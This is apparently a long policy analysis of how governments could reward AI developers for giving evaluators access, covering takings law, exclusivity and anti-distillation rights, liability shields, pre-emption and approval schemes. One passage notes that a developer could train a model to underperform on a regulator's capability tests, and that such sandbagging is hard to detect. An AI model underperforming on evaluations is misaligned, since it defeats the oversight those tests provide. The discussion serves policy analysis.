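The first major takings case about AI transparency concerns AB 2013, the California law on training-data summaries. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026)). Musser explains that xAI had not shown that such general summaries threatened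 any actual trade secret. The ruling therefore leaves largely open whether a state could make a developer publish a real trade secret.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), written before the ruling, Julius Hattingh expected xAI to struggle on this point. A developer with a valuable method for filtering its training data can say that it filters the data without revealing the method. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that a summary would reveal its trade secrets. California's position is weaker for older models, because the law covers those released since January 2022 and a developer cannot avoid it for them by leaving the market now.

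xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and asked it on 18 November to reverse the ruling. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law on the ground that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems.

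The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had recently rejected a similar claim by drug companies in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires them to explain large price increases and can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The court found that none of the three factors supported the companies' claim. Even Judge Carlos Bea, who thought part of the law violated free speech, agreed that it was not a taking, because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception. When the court ruled, Oregon had never published any of the thousands of items that companies had marked as trade secrets.

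The industry association PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in its petition (PhRMA, 2026) that the ruling prevents drug makers from ever bringing a takings claim over their trade secrets. On 22 June the justices asked for the federal government's opinion, which often means they are seriously considering a case. Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, an opponent of the Oregon law, notes in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026) that xAI filed a brief in the case. If the Supreme Court rules for the drug companies, xAI's position will improve too.

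### Evaluators, regulators and the public

A developer that shows its internals to an evaluator by agreement has no takings claim, because it chose to share them. They remain trade secrets as long as the evaluator keeps them confidential. If the law forced the developer to give an evaluator access, the developer could claim a taking on the grounds that it had lost control over who sees its secrets. That claim would probably be weak as long as competitors didn't learn the secrets. It would be stronger if the evaluator also worked for rivals and the law required no safeguards.

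The Texas tobacco law suggests that confidential disclosure to a government is also fairly safe, but the Monsanto ruling shows that an agency can take a trade secret without publishing it. The EPA had promised to keep data submitted from 1972 to 1978 confidential, so it could not use that data to approve a competitor's pesticide without compensating the company that submitted it. The same problem would arise if an AI regulator promised to keep one developer's safety research confidential and then used it to approve a competitor's model.

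Musser therefore advises legislators not to promise permanent secrecy and to state clearly when information may become public. Such terms would help a government in court, but developers that expected publication would probably volunteer less information. The pesticide rules suggest a reasonable compromise, in which a law could specify in advance that safety test results will be public and that weights and training methods will stay confidential except in an emergency.

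European regulators must also protect trade secrets, for instance under the AI Act, but the EU's highest court has let the medicines regulator release companies' clinical trial documents on request.

Forced publication raises the strongest takings claim, but how strong depends on what the developer must publish. Publishing the weights would permanently destroy the developer's most valuable secret, and publishing a detailed account of the model's training could be nearly as damaging. A general summary gives competitors little, and a finding that the model is dangerous mainly affects its reputation. Hattingh argues that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safer from such lawsuits than AB 2013 because they exempt trade secrets and address catastrophic risks.

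### Disclosure as a condition of doing business

A developer that discloses its model's internals in return for an optional reward has little basis for a takings claim, because it could refuse and still sell the model. Laws that require a company to disclose its secrets before it can sell at all are more contested. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions sometimes bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right, here the right to compensation, in return for a benefit.

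Supporters of such laws rely on the Supreme Court's statement that submitting data in return for registration "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the company knows the conditions and they are rationally connected to a legitimate public purpose. Some legal scholars conclude that a company has no claim over information it submits to the government without a promise of secrecy.

Others reply that a company should not have to surrender its property to get a licence. In the tobacco case, Torruella held that selling a legal product is not a benefit the state confers, and compared it to building on one's own land. Besides permission to sell, pesticide companies had received a period of exclusive use and a system for licensing their data. PhRMA similarly warns that governments could describe any confiscation as a condition of taking part in the market.

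Torruella's distinction is not very sharp, because pesticide companies also wanted mainly to sell a legal product. But the worry behind it is serious, because if wanting to sell in a state counted as consent, the state could demand almost any secret from any company. The Supreme Court also stressed that pesticides had long been regulated, which is much less true of AI. Hattingh thinks the industry's newness helps governments, because developers cannot yet point to a settled expectation of secrecy. That advantage will shrink the longer legislators wait.

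A law that gives developers something beyond permission to sell would be easier to defend on either view. Musser also recommends a procedure for compensating developers, since courts have less reason to strike down a law that provides for payment. The pesticide arbitrators could award money only when the EPA used a company's data for a rival, so an AI law that required publication would need to provide for compensation separately.

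## What exclusivity could mean for an AI model

Besides permission to sell, the most valuable thing a government could offer an AI developer is probably protection from competitors. This protection could take at least four forms.

| What the government would grant | Who could not do what | Who would enforce it | What the developer could disclose in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary right against copying | Nobody could train a competing model on the protected model's outputs without permission | The developer, by suing, or the government, through sanctions | Model internals, to evaluators in confidence |
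| Exclusive use of a safety file | Rivals could not use the developer's safety evidence to get their own models cleared | A regulator, by withholding clearance | The file, to the regulator in confidence, and perhaps a public summary |
| A patent-like registration | Nobody else could use the registered system or the process behind it | The developer, by suing | A public description, and a working version for anyone to test |
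| A ban on models of similar ability | Nobody else could sell a model about as capable, even one they had built independently | A regulator, by testing every model | Almost anything the government asked for |

### The missing approval gate

Of the possible forms of exclusivity, exclusive use of a safety file is the closest to the data exclusivity that drug companies get. Data exclusivity works only because a generic maker needs the FDA's approval and has to rely on the originator's trials to get it. American law requires no such approval for AI models. A rival can release its model without using another developer's safety file, so a rule against relying on that file would not protect the developer from competition.

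The government sometimes keeps models off the market. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) reports that when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. Londoño calls the result a licensing system in disguise. But officials relied on verbal evidence and never published a safety standard, so there was no file for a rival to reuse or a law to protect.

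Even under a formal approval system, exclusive rights to safety test data would probably not be worth much to an AI developer. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original drug, so the original trials are good evidence about the copy. But two developers' models have different weights, so tests of one are poor evidence about the other. A regulator would want new tests for each model, and a rival could afford them at the audit costs that Brundage and colleagues estimate. The main exception is a company that adapts another developer's model, because the original safety file would help it. However, a developer that publishes its weights has already chosen to let others build on them.

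The government should not extend the right to the methods in the file, such as a new way to detect sabotage. Doing so would make the right more valuable, but it would stop other developers from using those methods to make their own models safer.

### What developers own now

A right against copying would not require regulators to approve models before release, because a developer could enforce it in court. It would also fill a gap in trade secret law, which protects weights against theft but allows reverse engineering (working out how a product works by studying it). A company can distil a model using only its answers, without access to the weights. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares this to a student who attends a professor's public lectures and then builds a shorter course from the notes.

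Copyright is little help either, because developers probably have no copyright in what their models write. They rely instead on terms of use, which typically forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce these terms. Some courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, and antitrust law may rule out a term meant to limit competition. The terms also bind only the customer who accepted them, so if that customer posts the outputs online, a competitor who has not accepted the terms can train on them. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, although some had suspended accounts.

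European law also has no special intellectual-property right for AI systems, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) suggests that model weights may qualify for the EU's database right, which rewards substantial investment in a collection of data. But only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold that right.

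Developers' claims to own their models also conflict with authors' claims about the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model's weights contain a copy of a copyrighted book, copying the model also infringes the copyright. A developer that sent its weights to an evaluator might therefore break the law, which is one more reason to let evaluators work on the developer's servers. The conflict also weakens the moral case for a right against distillation. In slides on distillation, the legal scholar Terry Guan calls this a "clean-hands" problem, because a developer that trained on other people's work without consent has weak grounds to complain when someone distills its model.

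### Protection against distillation

Distillation became a national security issue in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (IIPLA, *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*). By July, the company was saying that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). That month, a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). American intelligence and security agencies issued their own warning in September (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal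 US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

Congress's main response to model theft is the U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It would give federal agencies 180 days to identify foreign entities that extract the abilities of closed American models by evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking the developer's terms. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the government would also publish a list of attackers and decide whether to restrict exports to them, and could freeze their assets.

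The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. A second, bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on distillation. One of its sponsors argues that staying ahead is very expensive and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation.

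The model theft bill, as introduced, offers developers protection without requiring them to open anything to evaluators. Owners of models that attackers have targeted could choose whether to help the government study the problem. If Congress passes the bill in this form, it will give developers something they want without getting better evaluations in return. The bill is also aimed at foreign entities, so it would not protect an American company from another American company that distilled its model.

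Congress could instead offer a broader right in exchange for access. A developer that gave evaluators inside access on fixed terms could, for perhaps a year, sue anyone who trained a competing model on its outputs without permission. The best argument for this right is that it would make disclosure less risky, because no competitor could lawfully train on leaked raw reasoning. Eisenberg makes a similar argument for publishing drug trial data. The right would also restrict competition less than a patent, because competitors could still reach the same abilities through their own research.

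Developers already try to block distillation by technical means, such as slightly altering a model's outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that such a defence can pass its tests and still fail against a more capable attacker. This risk strengthens the case for legal protection.

The nearest published proposal is Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*. It would permit good-faith reverse engineering of publicly available outputs and give researchers and auditors broad safe harbours. Companies that directly cloned protected weights for commercial use would face a levy and a short period of compulsory licensing, in which the owner would have to license the weights. All these immunities would be conditional on transparency and safety duties, but the immunities seem mostly to benefit people who copy or study a model, so the duties would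 not necessarily fall on its developer. Nobody appears to have worked out a complete drug-style scheme for AI, with a fixed term of protection, a list of required disclosures and an agency to check compliance.

Henderson and Lemley oppose letting developers use contracts to create something close to copyright, because this hinders honest research and limits competition. They prefer legislation that separates good uses of AI from bad ones. That leaves room for a narrow right against copying, though its boundaries would matter. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the American bill but objects that it relies heavily on terms of service, which companies write for themselves and change often. She would ban only systematic extraction combined with account fraud, and would protect academic research, open-source development and security testing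 by statute. Evaluators would need similar protection under any right against distillation, because their tests can look like attempts to copy the model.

A developer would also have to prove that a competitor had copied its model. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to mark a model's outputs so that another model trained on them shows a statistical trace. The test estimates how likely a model that wasn't trained on those outputs would be to show the same trace by chance. If a court accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match and a developer tested 200 such models, the probability of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Even a genuine match might not prove deliberate copying, because the competitor could have collected the outputs from public web pages without knowing where they came from.

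Even a well-enforced exclusivity right would not protect a developer from bad publicity, or from an evaluator who remembered a training method and later used it at another company.

### Registering a system in return for disclosure

The law professor Charlotte Tschider proposed a different bargain in *Beyond the "Black Box"* (Denver Law Review, 2021). She starts from the Plant Patents Act of 1930. Before it, breeders could not patent new plants, partly because patent law excluded natural phenomena and partly because nobody could describe a plant variety as precisely as the law required. Congress wanted more private plant breeding, so it made new varieties patentable and relaxed the rule on written descriptions. Tschider thinks Congress could make a similar exception for AI systems, whose algorithms are also hard to patent and hard to describe.

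The developer would register the process that produced the model, the system around it, or both. It would have to disclose the system's purpose, risks and benefits, and how it was built, and could no longer treat the disclosed material as a trade secret. In return it would get exclusive rights for less than the usual 20 years. Tschider leaves the exact term to studies of each industry.

Tschider would also require a working version of the model that anyone could test through a link on the patent office's website. Competitors, advocacy groups and government agencies could send it inputs, study the outputs and post their findings there. The developer would have to save a copy of the model at least once a month and keep the link working even after its exclusive rights ended.

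This is the most detailed proposal for exchanging exclusivity for disclosure in AI, but it suits systems that decide on loans or read medical scans much better than it suits frontier models. Testers would have only black-box access, which many people already have to commercial models. Tschider considered the risk of reverse engineering low because the algorithms are so hard to understand, but distillation now lets a competitor copy much of a model's ability without understanding how it works. A public link would give competitors a steady supply of outputs to train on, and would be dangerous if the model could help someone build a weapon. The monthly copies are a better idea, because they would show evaluators how a model had changed if the developer shared them in confidence.

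The exclusive right might also be hard to enforce. A drug company can buy a rival's pill and analyse it, but an AI developer usually can't tell from a rival's model how the rival trained it. A developer that published its training process could therefore give up a secret in return for a right it could rarely enforce.

Tschider suggests that the government could withdraw exclusivity from an unsafe or unfair system until new tests showed that the developer had fixed it. Customers would benefit, but developers would have a reason to keep evaluators away from anything alarming. Paediatric exclusivity avoids this problem because the company earns the same reward whatever the study finds.

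### How long a model stays valuable

All these rights would last for a limited time, and AI models lose their commercial value much faster than drugs do. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 over roughly the same months. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer are a year or less behind the frontier. A company that stopped improving its model would struggle to keep its customers.

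To see how this affects the value of exclusivity, suppose a model earns $100 million in its first month and its sales then fall by about 19% a month, the rate at which Epoch estimates costs fall. It would earn about $520 million over its lifetime.

| When six months of protection begins | Sales in those six months |
|---|---|
| At release | $375 million |
| Six months after release | $104 million |
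| One year after release | $29 million |
| Five years after release | about $1,000 |

Actual sales might fall more slowly, because some customers stay with a familiar product and a developer can cut its price and sell more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the fall in cost ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. But even with a threefold annual fall, six months of protection starting five years after release would cover sales worth less than half a percent of what the model earned in its first six months.

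Protection added at the end of an existing term, as in paediatric exclusivity, would be almost worthless to an AI developer because models are replaced so soon. The period would have to start at release, and the government would have to decide quickly who qualified. If that decision took as long as a ruling on a drug patent extension, most models would already have been replaced several times.

A right against distillation could still be worth having. If competitors would catch up with the model in the example in six months by distilling it, but would take a year without distillation, the right would protect at most $104 million of sales, about a fifth of the lifetime total. That is far more than the cost of an audit, though it may not make up for the developer's risk from showing its internals. The benefit would be smaller if competitors caught up sooner on their own or if the developer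 would have kept some of those sales anyway.

### Banning models of similar ability

A ban on selling models of similar ability would be the most valuable of the four rights and by far the most harmful because, unlike a right against copying or exclusive use of a safety file, it would block rivals that reached the same abilities independently. None of the drug exclusivities described so far is as broad as this ban. Even orphan exclusivity lets another company sell a different drug for the same disease.

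The regulator would first have to decide which models counted as similar. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Globaia charts the best model's rise from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A law might protect the holder against any model within seven points, or about half a year of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports. But one model may be better at programming and another at biology, and a single score wouldn't show the difference. A developer could also get around this protection by training a model to do badly on the regulator's tests. Evaluators already find it hard to detect models that perform below their abilities on tests, and this rule would give developers an incentive to build them.

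Being first would also matter far too much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, made by rival companies, led its index together in November. Under a six-month ban, whichever company qualified first could have kept the other's best model off the market. On the assumptions used in the table, the excluded model would have lost nearly three-quarters of its earning power by the time its developer could sell it. With training costs rising about 3.5-fold a year, no company could comfortably risk that, so each would have a strong reason to rush its training and safety tests. The excluded company could also keep using its model internally, where outsiders would see less of it.

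Customers would pay more, because a developer without close competitors has little reason to cut its prices. They would also depend on one company. When Anthropic withdrew Fable, businesses could turn to other developers' models. If the law had kept comparable models off the market, businesses would have had only weaker ones to turn to.

The government could soften the ban by letting any developer sell its model if it disclosed enough. This would end the race to be first and restore competition among developers that qualified. But the ban would then exclude only developers that refused to disclose, which would make it a licensing requirement rather than a form of exclusivity.

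### Foreign and open-weight developers

American exclusivity would have the least effect on developers outside the country, especially those that publish their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The committees looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They warned that anyone can download such a model, modify it, rename it and build it into other products. A court order against the original developer would not remove those copies.

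Chinese developers are also close behind. The House report describes a Chinese open-weight model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If distillation contributed to the Chinese model's abilities, a right against copying might have slowed its development, but only if the United States could have penalized a company in China. Just Security argues that sanctions could do this. It also notes that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese models, and that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories quickly spread to others.

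If exclusivity raised American prices, more customers would turn to foreign models with published weights. Evaluators could study those weights, but the developers would not have to show them the training data, internal tests or incident records.

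## Other rewards for opening models to evaluators

A government could reward disclosure without restricting competition by offering developers protection from lawsuits, relief from state laws or quicker permission to release a model. Some developers might value these more than a short period of exclusivity. But under most existing proposals, developers would only have to publish documents, and evaluators would get less access than METR already has at Anthropic.

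### Protection from lawsuits

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model to serve a client and the model makes a mistake. If a doctor prescribed a dangerous dose because a model recommended it, the patient could still sue the doctor, but could sue the developer only if it had acted recklessly or worse.

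To qualify, the developer would have to tell professionals clearly about the model's known limits and failures. It would also have to publish two documents before release and keep them current:

- a **model card**, which describes the sources of the training data, the developer's tests and their results, and the model's limits and safeguards, at least as rigorously as other companies do;
- a **model specification**, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers.

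The developer could redact parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. California's SB 53 is more lenient, since it lets developers redact any trade secret. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline and someone was harmed as a result, it would lose its immunity.

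These are demanding terms for public disclosure, but no evaluator would see the weights, the training data or the full test results, or check that the model card was accurate. The reward also has little to do with the dangers that concern evaluators most. If a criminal used a model in a cyberattack, the Act would not protect the developer, because no professional was using the model to serve a client.

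The usual objection is that immunity leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Lummis has replied that the bill does not grant blanket immunity, because developers must publish enough for professionals to choose their tools sensibly (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). A large hospital might have staff who can use a model specification that way, but a lawyer working alone probably doesn't. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

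California's SB 813 originally offered a stronger reward but lost almost all of it before becoming law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which the state's attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have been a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. Developers would have had to disclose to the certifier the risks they had detected, their incident reports and their safety measures.

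Each certifier would have written its own plan for obtaining this information, and the attorney general could not have changed it. A certifier could therefore have attracted customers by asking for less. The attorney general could have removed a certifier if a model it had approved caused significant harm, but not in time to prevent that harm. The committee also warned that companies with immunity have less reason to be careful, and noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

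By May 2025 legislators had weakened the defence to a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This reasonably answered the committee's worry, because a careless developer could still have lost. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later version of the bill dropped the presumption too.

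Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell a jury that it had an audit, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor, nor does it specify what an auditor must see. The state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organisation", its term for an expert auditor.

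A companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared a separate Californian system of standards. The two laws may help create a profession of AI auditors, but they give developers little reason to give those auditors access to their models.

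### Relief from state laws

Developers dislike following different rules in different states. Congress could override (pre-empt) state laws in return for federal duties to disclose. Dean Ball, a policy writer who briefly advised the White House on AI, drafted a bill along these lines, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025).

Under the draft, a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years would have to publish a safety framework. The framework would state which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what it does when it finds one, and when it would stop training or withdraw a model. Companies with at least 25 million monthly users and products that minors might use would also have to publish a specification of how their models should behave. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both requirements. For three years,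 states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health, or disclosure.

The draft would do very little for evaluators. A developer would have to explain when it uses outside assessors and how it restricts their access, but it could apparently comply by explaining that it gives them almost none. It could move sensitive details to a confidential annex, and the section on frameworks would not force it to publish trade secrets. The draft would also block the state laws for every developer, even one that broke the federal rules, though that developer might face federal penalties.

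Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have since proposed an exchange that would require much more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first version, published in June, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this would turn the minimum that states now require into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces.

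The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, partly meets Steinhauser's objection. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic risk only in the areas it regulates: transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. But the summary mentions no time limit on the pre-emption.

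In return, every large developer would have to undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a redacted version. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. The organisation could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, and would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. If it found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

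This is the only pre-emption proposal considered here that would clearly secure inside access in return. It would also bind developers that did not want the exchange, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce it alongside the federal government, which would help if federal officials neglected enforcement, as the FDA has neglected to impose fines for missing trial results. But the House had only referred the bill to committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Opposition to pre-emption also continues. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt since December 2025.

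### Protection from copyright claims

A developer that shows an evaluator its training data may also give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. American courts can award damages from $750 for each registered work that a company has unlawfully copied, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For a dataset with 100,000 such works, damages could run from $75 million to $15 billion. Few other rewards could be worth as much to a developer as legal protection from such a claim.

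Congress could protect developers from copyright claims if they revealed their training data. It offered internet companies a similar exchange in 1998. A website that hosts users' uploads can avoid damages for infringing material if it meets certain conditions, such as removing the material promptly when the copyright owner complains.

But a broad protection of this kind would reward developers with other people's property, and the companies that had copied the most without permission would gain the most. Authors might sue the government for taking their rights without compensation. A defender of the exchange could answer that authors would gain too, because disclosure could reveal uses they would otherwise never discover and so could not charge for, and that the law could set a royalty for them.

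Evaluators could manage with a much narrower protection. A law could bar copyright holders from obtaining an evaluator's notes, or from using in court what a developer had shown the evaluator in confidence. Authors would keep all their current claims and could still gather evidence from the developer in the usual way. The law would remove only the additional risk that a developer takes on by letting an evaluator look. This would make confidential disclosure easier with little disadvantage to anyone, though it would not help the public learn what the data contain.

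### Permission to deploy

Under an approval scheme, developers must give evaluators access to their models before they can enter the market. *Certified Safe* proposes a detailed scheme of this kind, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's abilities to grow, and the regulator verifies the agreed security measures.
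2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that states how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

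The regulator would therefore follow a model from before its training until after its release, longer than any of OpenAI's current assessors will. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or how to design reliable experiments for all of them. It also acknowledges that the amount of computing is a crude guide to danger, that the process could slow American developers down, and that a company might use an unapproved model internally.

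Despite these objections, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in a June 2026 essay for mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the essay and notes that Anthropic was more cautious in 2024, when it expected some such requirement eventually but thought it too early to set the standards.

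Under an approval scheme, the government could offer faster review to developers that gave evaluators more than the minimum access. The model in the earlier example earns $100 million in its first month and then loses value quickly. If rivals' progress erodes its value whether or not it is on sale, a month's delay costs the developer roughly that $100 million. Saving even a few weeks would be worth more than most audits cost.

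The drug vouchers promise a faster review, which may force reviewers to rush. Starting the review earlier would be safer. For some important drugs, the FDA already accepts finished parts of an application before the rest is ready. Similarly, an AI developer that shared checkpoints and training records during development could get a quicker decision because evaluators would already have done much of their work. But the United States would first have to create an approval process for AI models.

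### Contracts, insurance and competition law

Governments that buy AI can require access in their contracts without passing a new law. Cloud-computing companies that want to hold US federal data normally have an accredited outside assessor test their security, and federal agencies can read the results. A similar rule for AI could require vendors to give an evaluator access. The US government has so far been cautious about asking for internals. President Trump's July 2025 order on political bias in language models instructed agencies to accept documents such as prompts, specifications and evaluations, and to avoid requiring weights where practicable.

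A developer that disliked the terms could give up federal sales, which might leave the government with fewer good models to choose from. But an agency that uses a model for sensitive work needs to know how the model behaves anyway, so it has a reason to ask for access even if some vendors refuse.

Insurers could charge developers less if they pass an outside evaluation. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. But an insurer has no direct financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. Suppose an evaluation cuts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. This saves society $500,000 a year on average, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $200 million saves only $100,000. It would therefore not offer a discount large enough to cover even the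 cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The government could require developers to carry much more insurance, but insurers may not be willing to sell it.

Developers that cooperate on safety, for instance by warning each other about attacks or agreeing on common tests, could run into competition law. Officials could promise not to treat this cooperation as collusion if the companies also shared the information with evaluators. Congress has done something similar for computer security. Roll Call reports that a 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have extended it to 2035.

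Critics of antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation fear that rivals would use safety meetings to agree on prices or delay products. A narrow exemption could exclude both subjects and let officials attend. The larger problem is that an exemption would rarely persuade developers to open model internals, because a developer acting alone does not need one to admit an evaluator.

### What companies report about themselves

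Regulators in other industries have offered leniency to companies that report their own failures. Since the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct violations of environmental law. A company generally has 21 days to report a violation and 60 days to correct it. If the company found the problem through a systematic audit, the EPA waives the punitive part of the fine. Otherwise, it normally reduces that part by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

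In a 2004 paper, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared these disclosures with the violations the EPA found through its own enforcement and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. This discouraging result is partly due to the EPA's rules, which exclude violations that caused serious harm and those found through monitoring the law already required. A company with a serious problem therefore often had nothing to gain under this policy by coming forward.

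Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. They later found that companies that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the disclosures may have reflected real effort even when the violations were small. The 2008 result suggests that leniency works best when a company expects someone to find the problem anyway.

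Aviation has been more successful at learning about dangerous mistakes. In 1974 an airliner crashed into a hillside near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same error and narrowly avoided a crash, but that airline's warning never reached the rest of the industry. Two years later the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and warns the industry about hazards. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although crimes and accidents do not qualify.

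NASA has received more than two million reports, and they have exposed many hazards before anyone died. The reports can't be used to estimate how common each hazard is, because people choose what to report. Pilots also gain the most from reporting a mistake when a controller has probably noticed it. The system works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone. AI developers' staff might likewise speak more openly to an evaluator that could not fine their employer.

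A separate FAA programme, which spares airlines penalties for violations they disclose, shows how such leniency can go wrong. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. But an FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying the planes for about a week, and six of them turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors exposed the affair, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million. A similar promise to AI developers would have to require them to correct the danger as well as report it.

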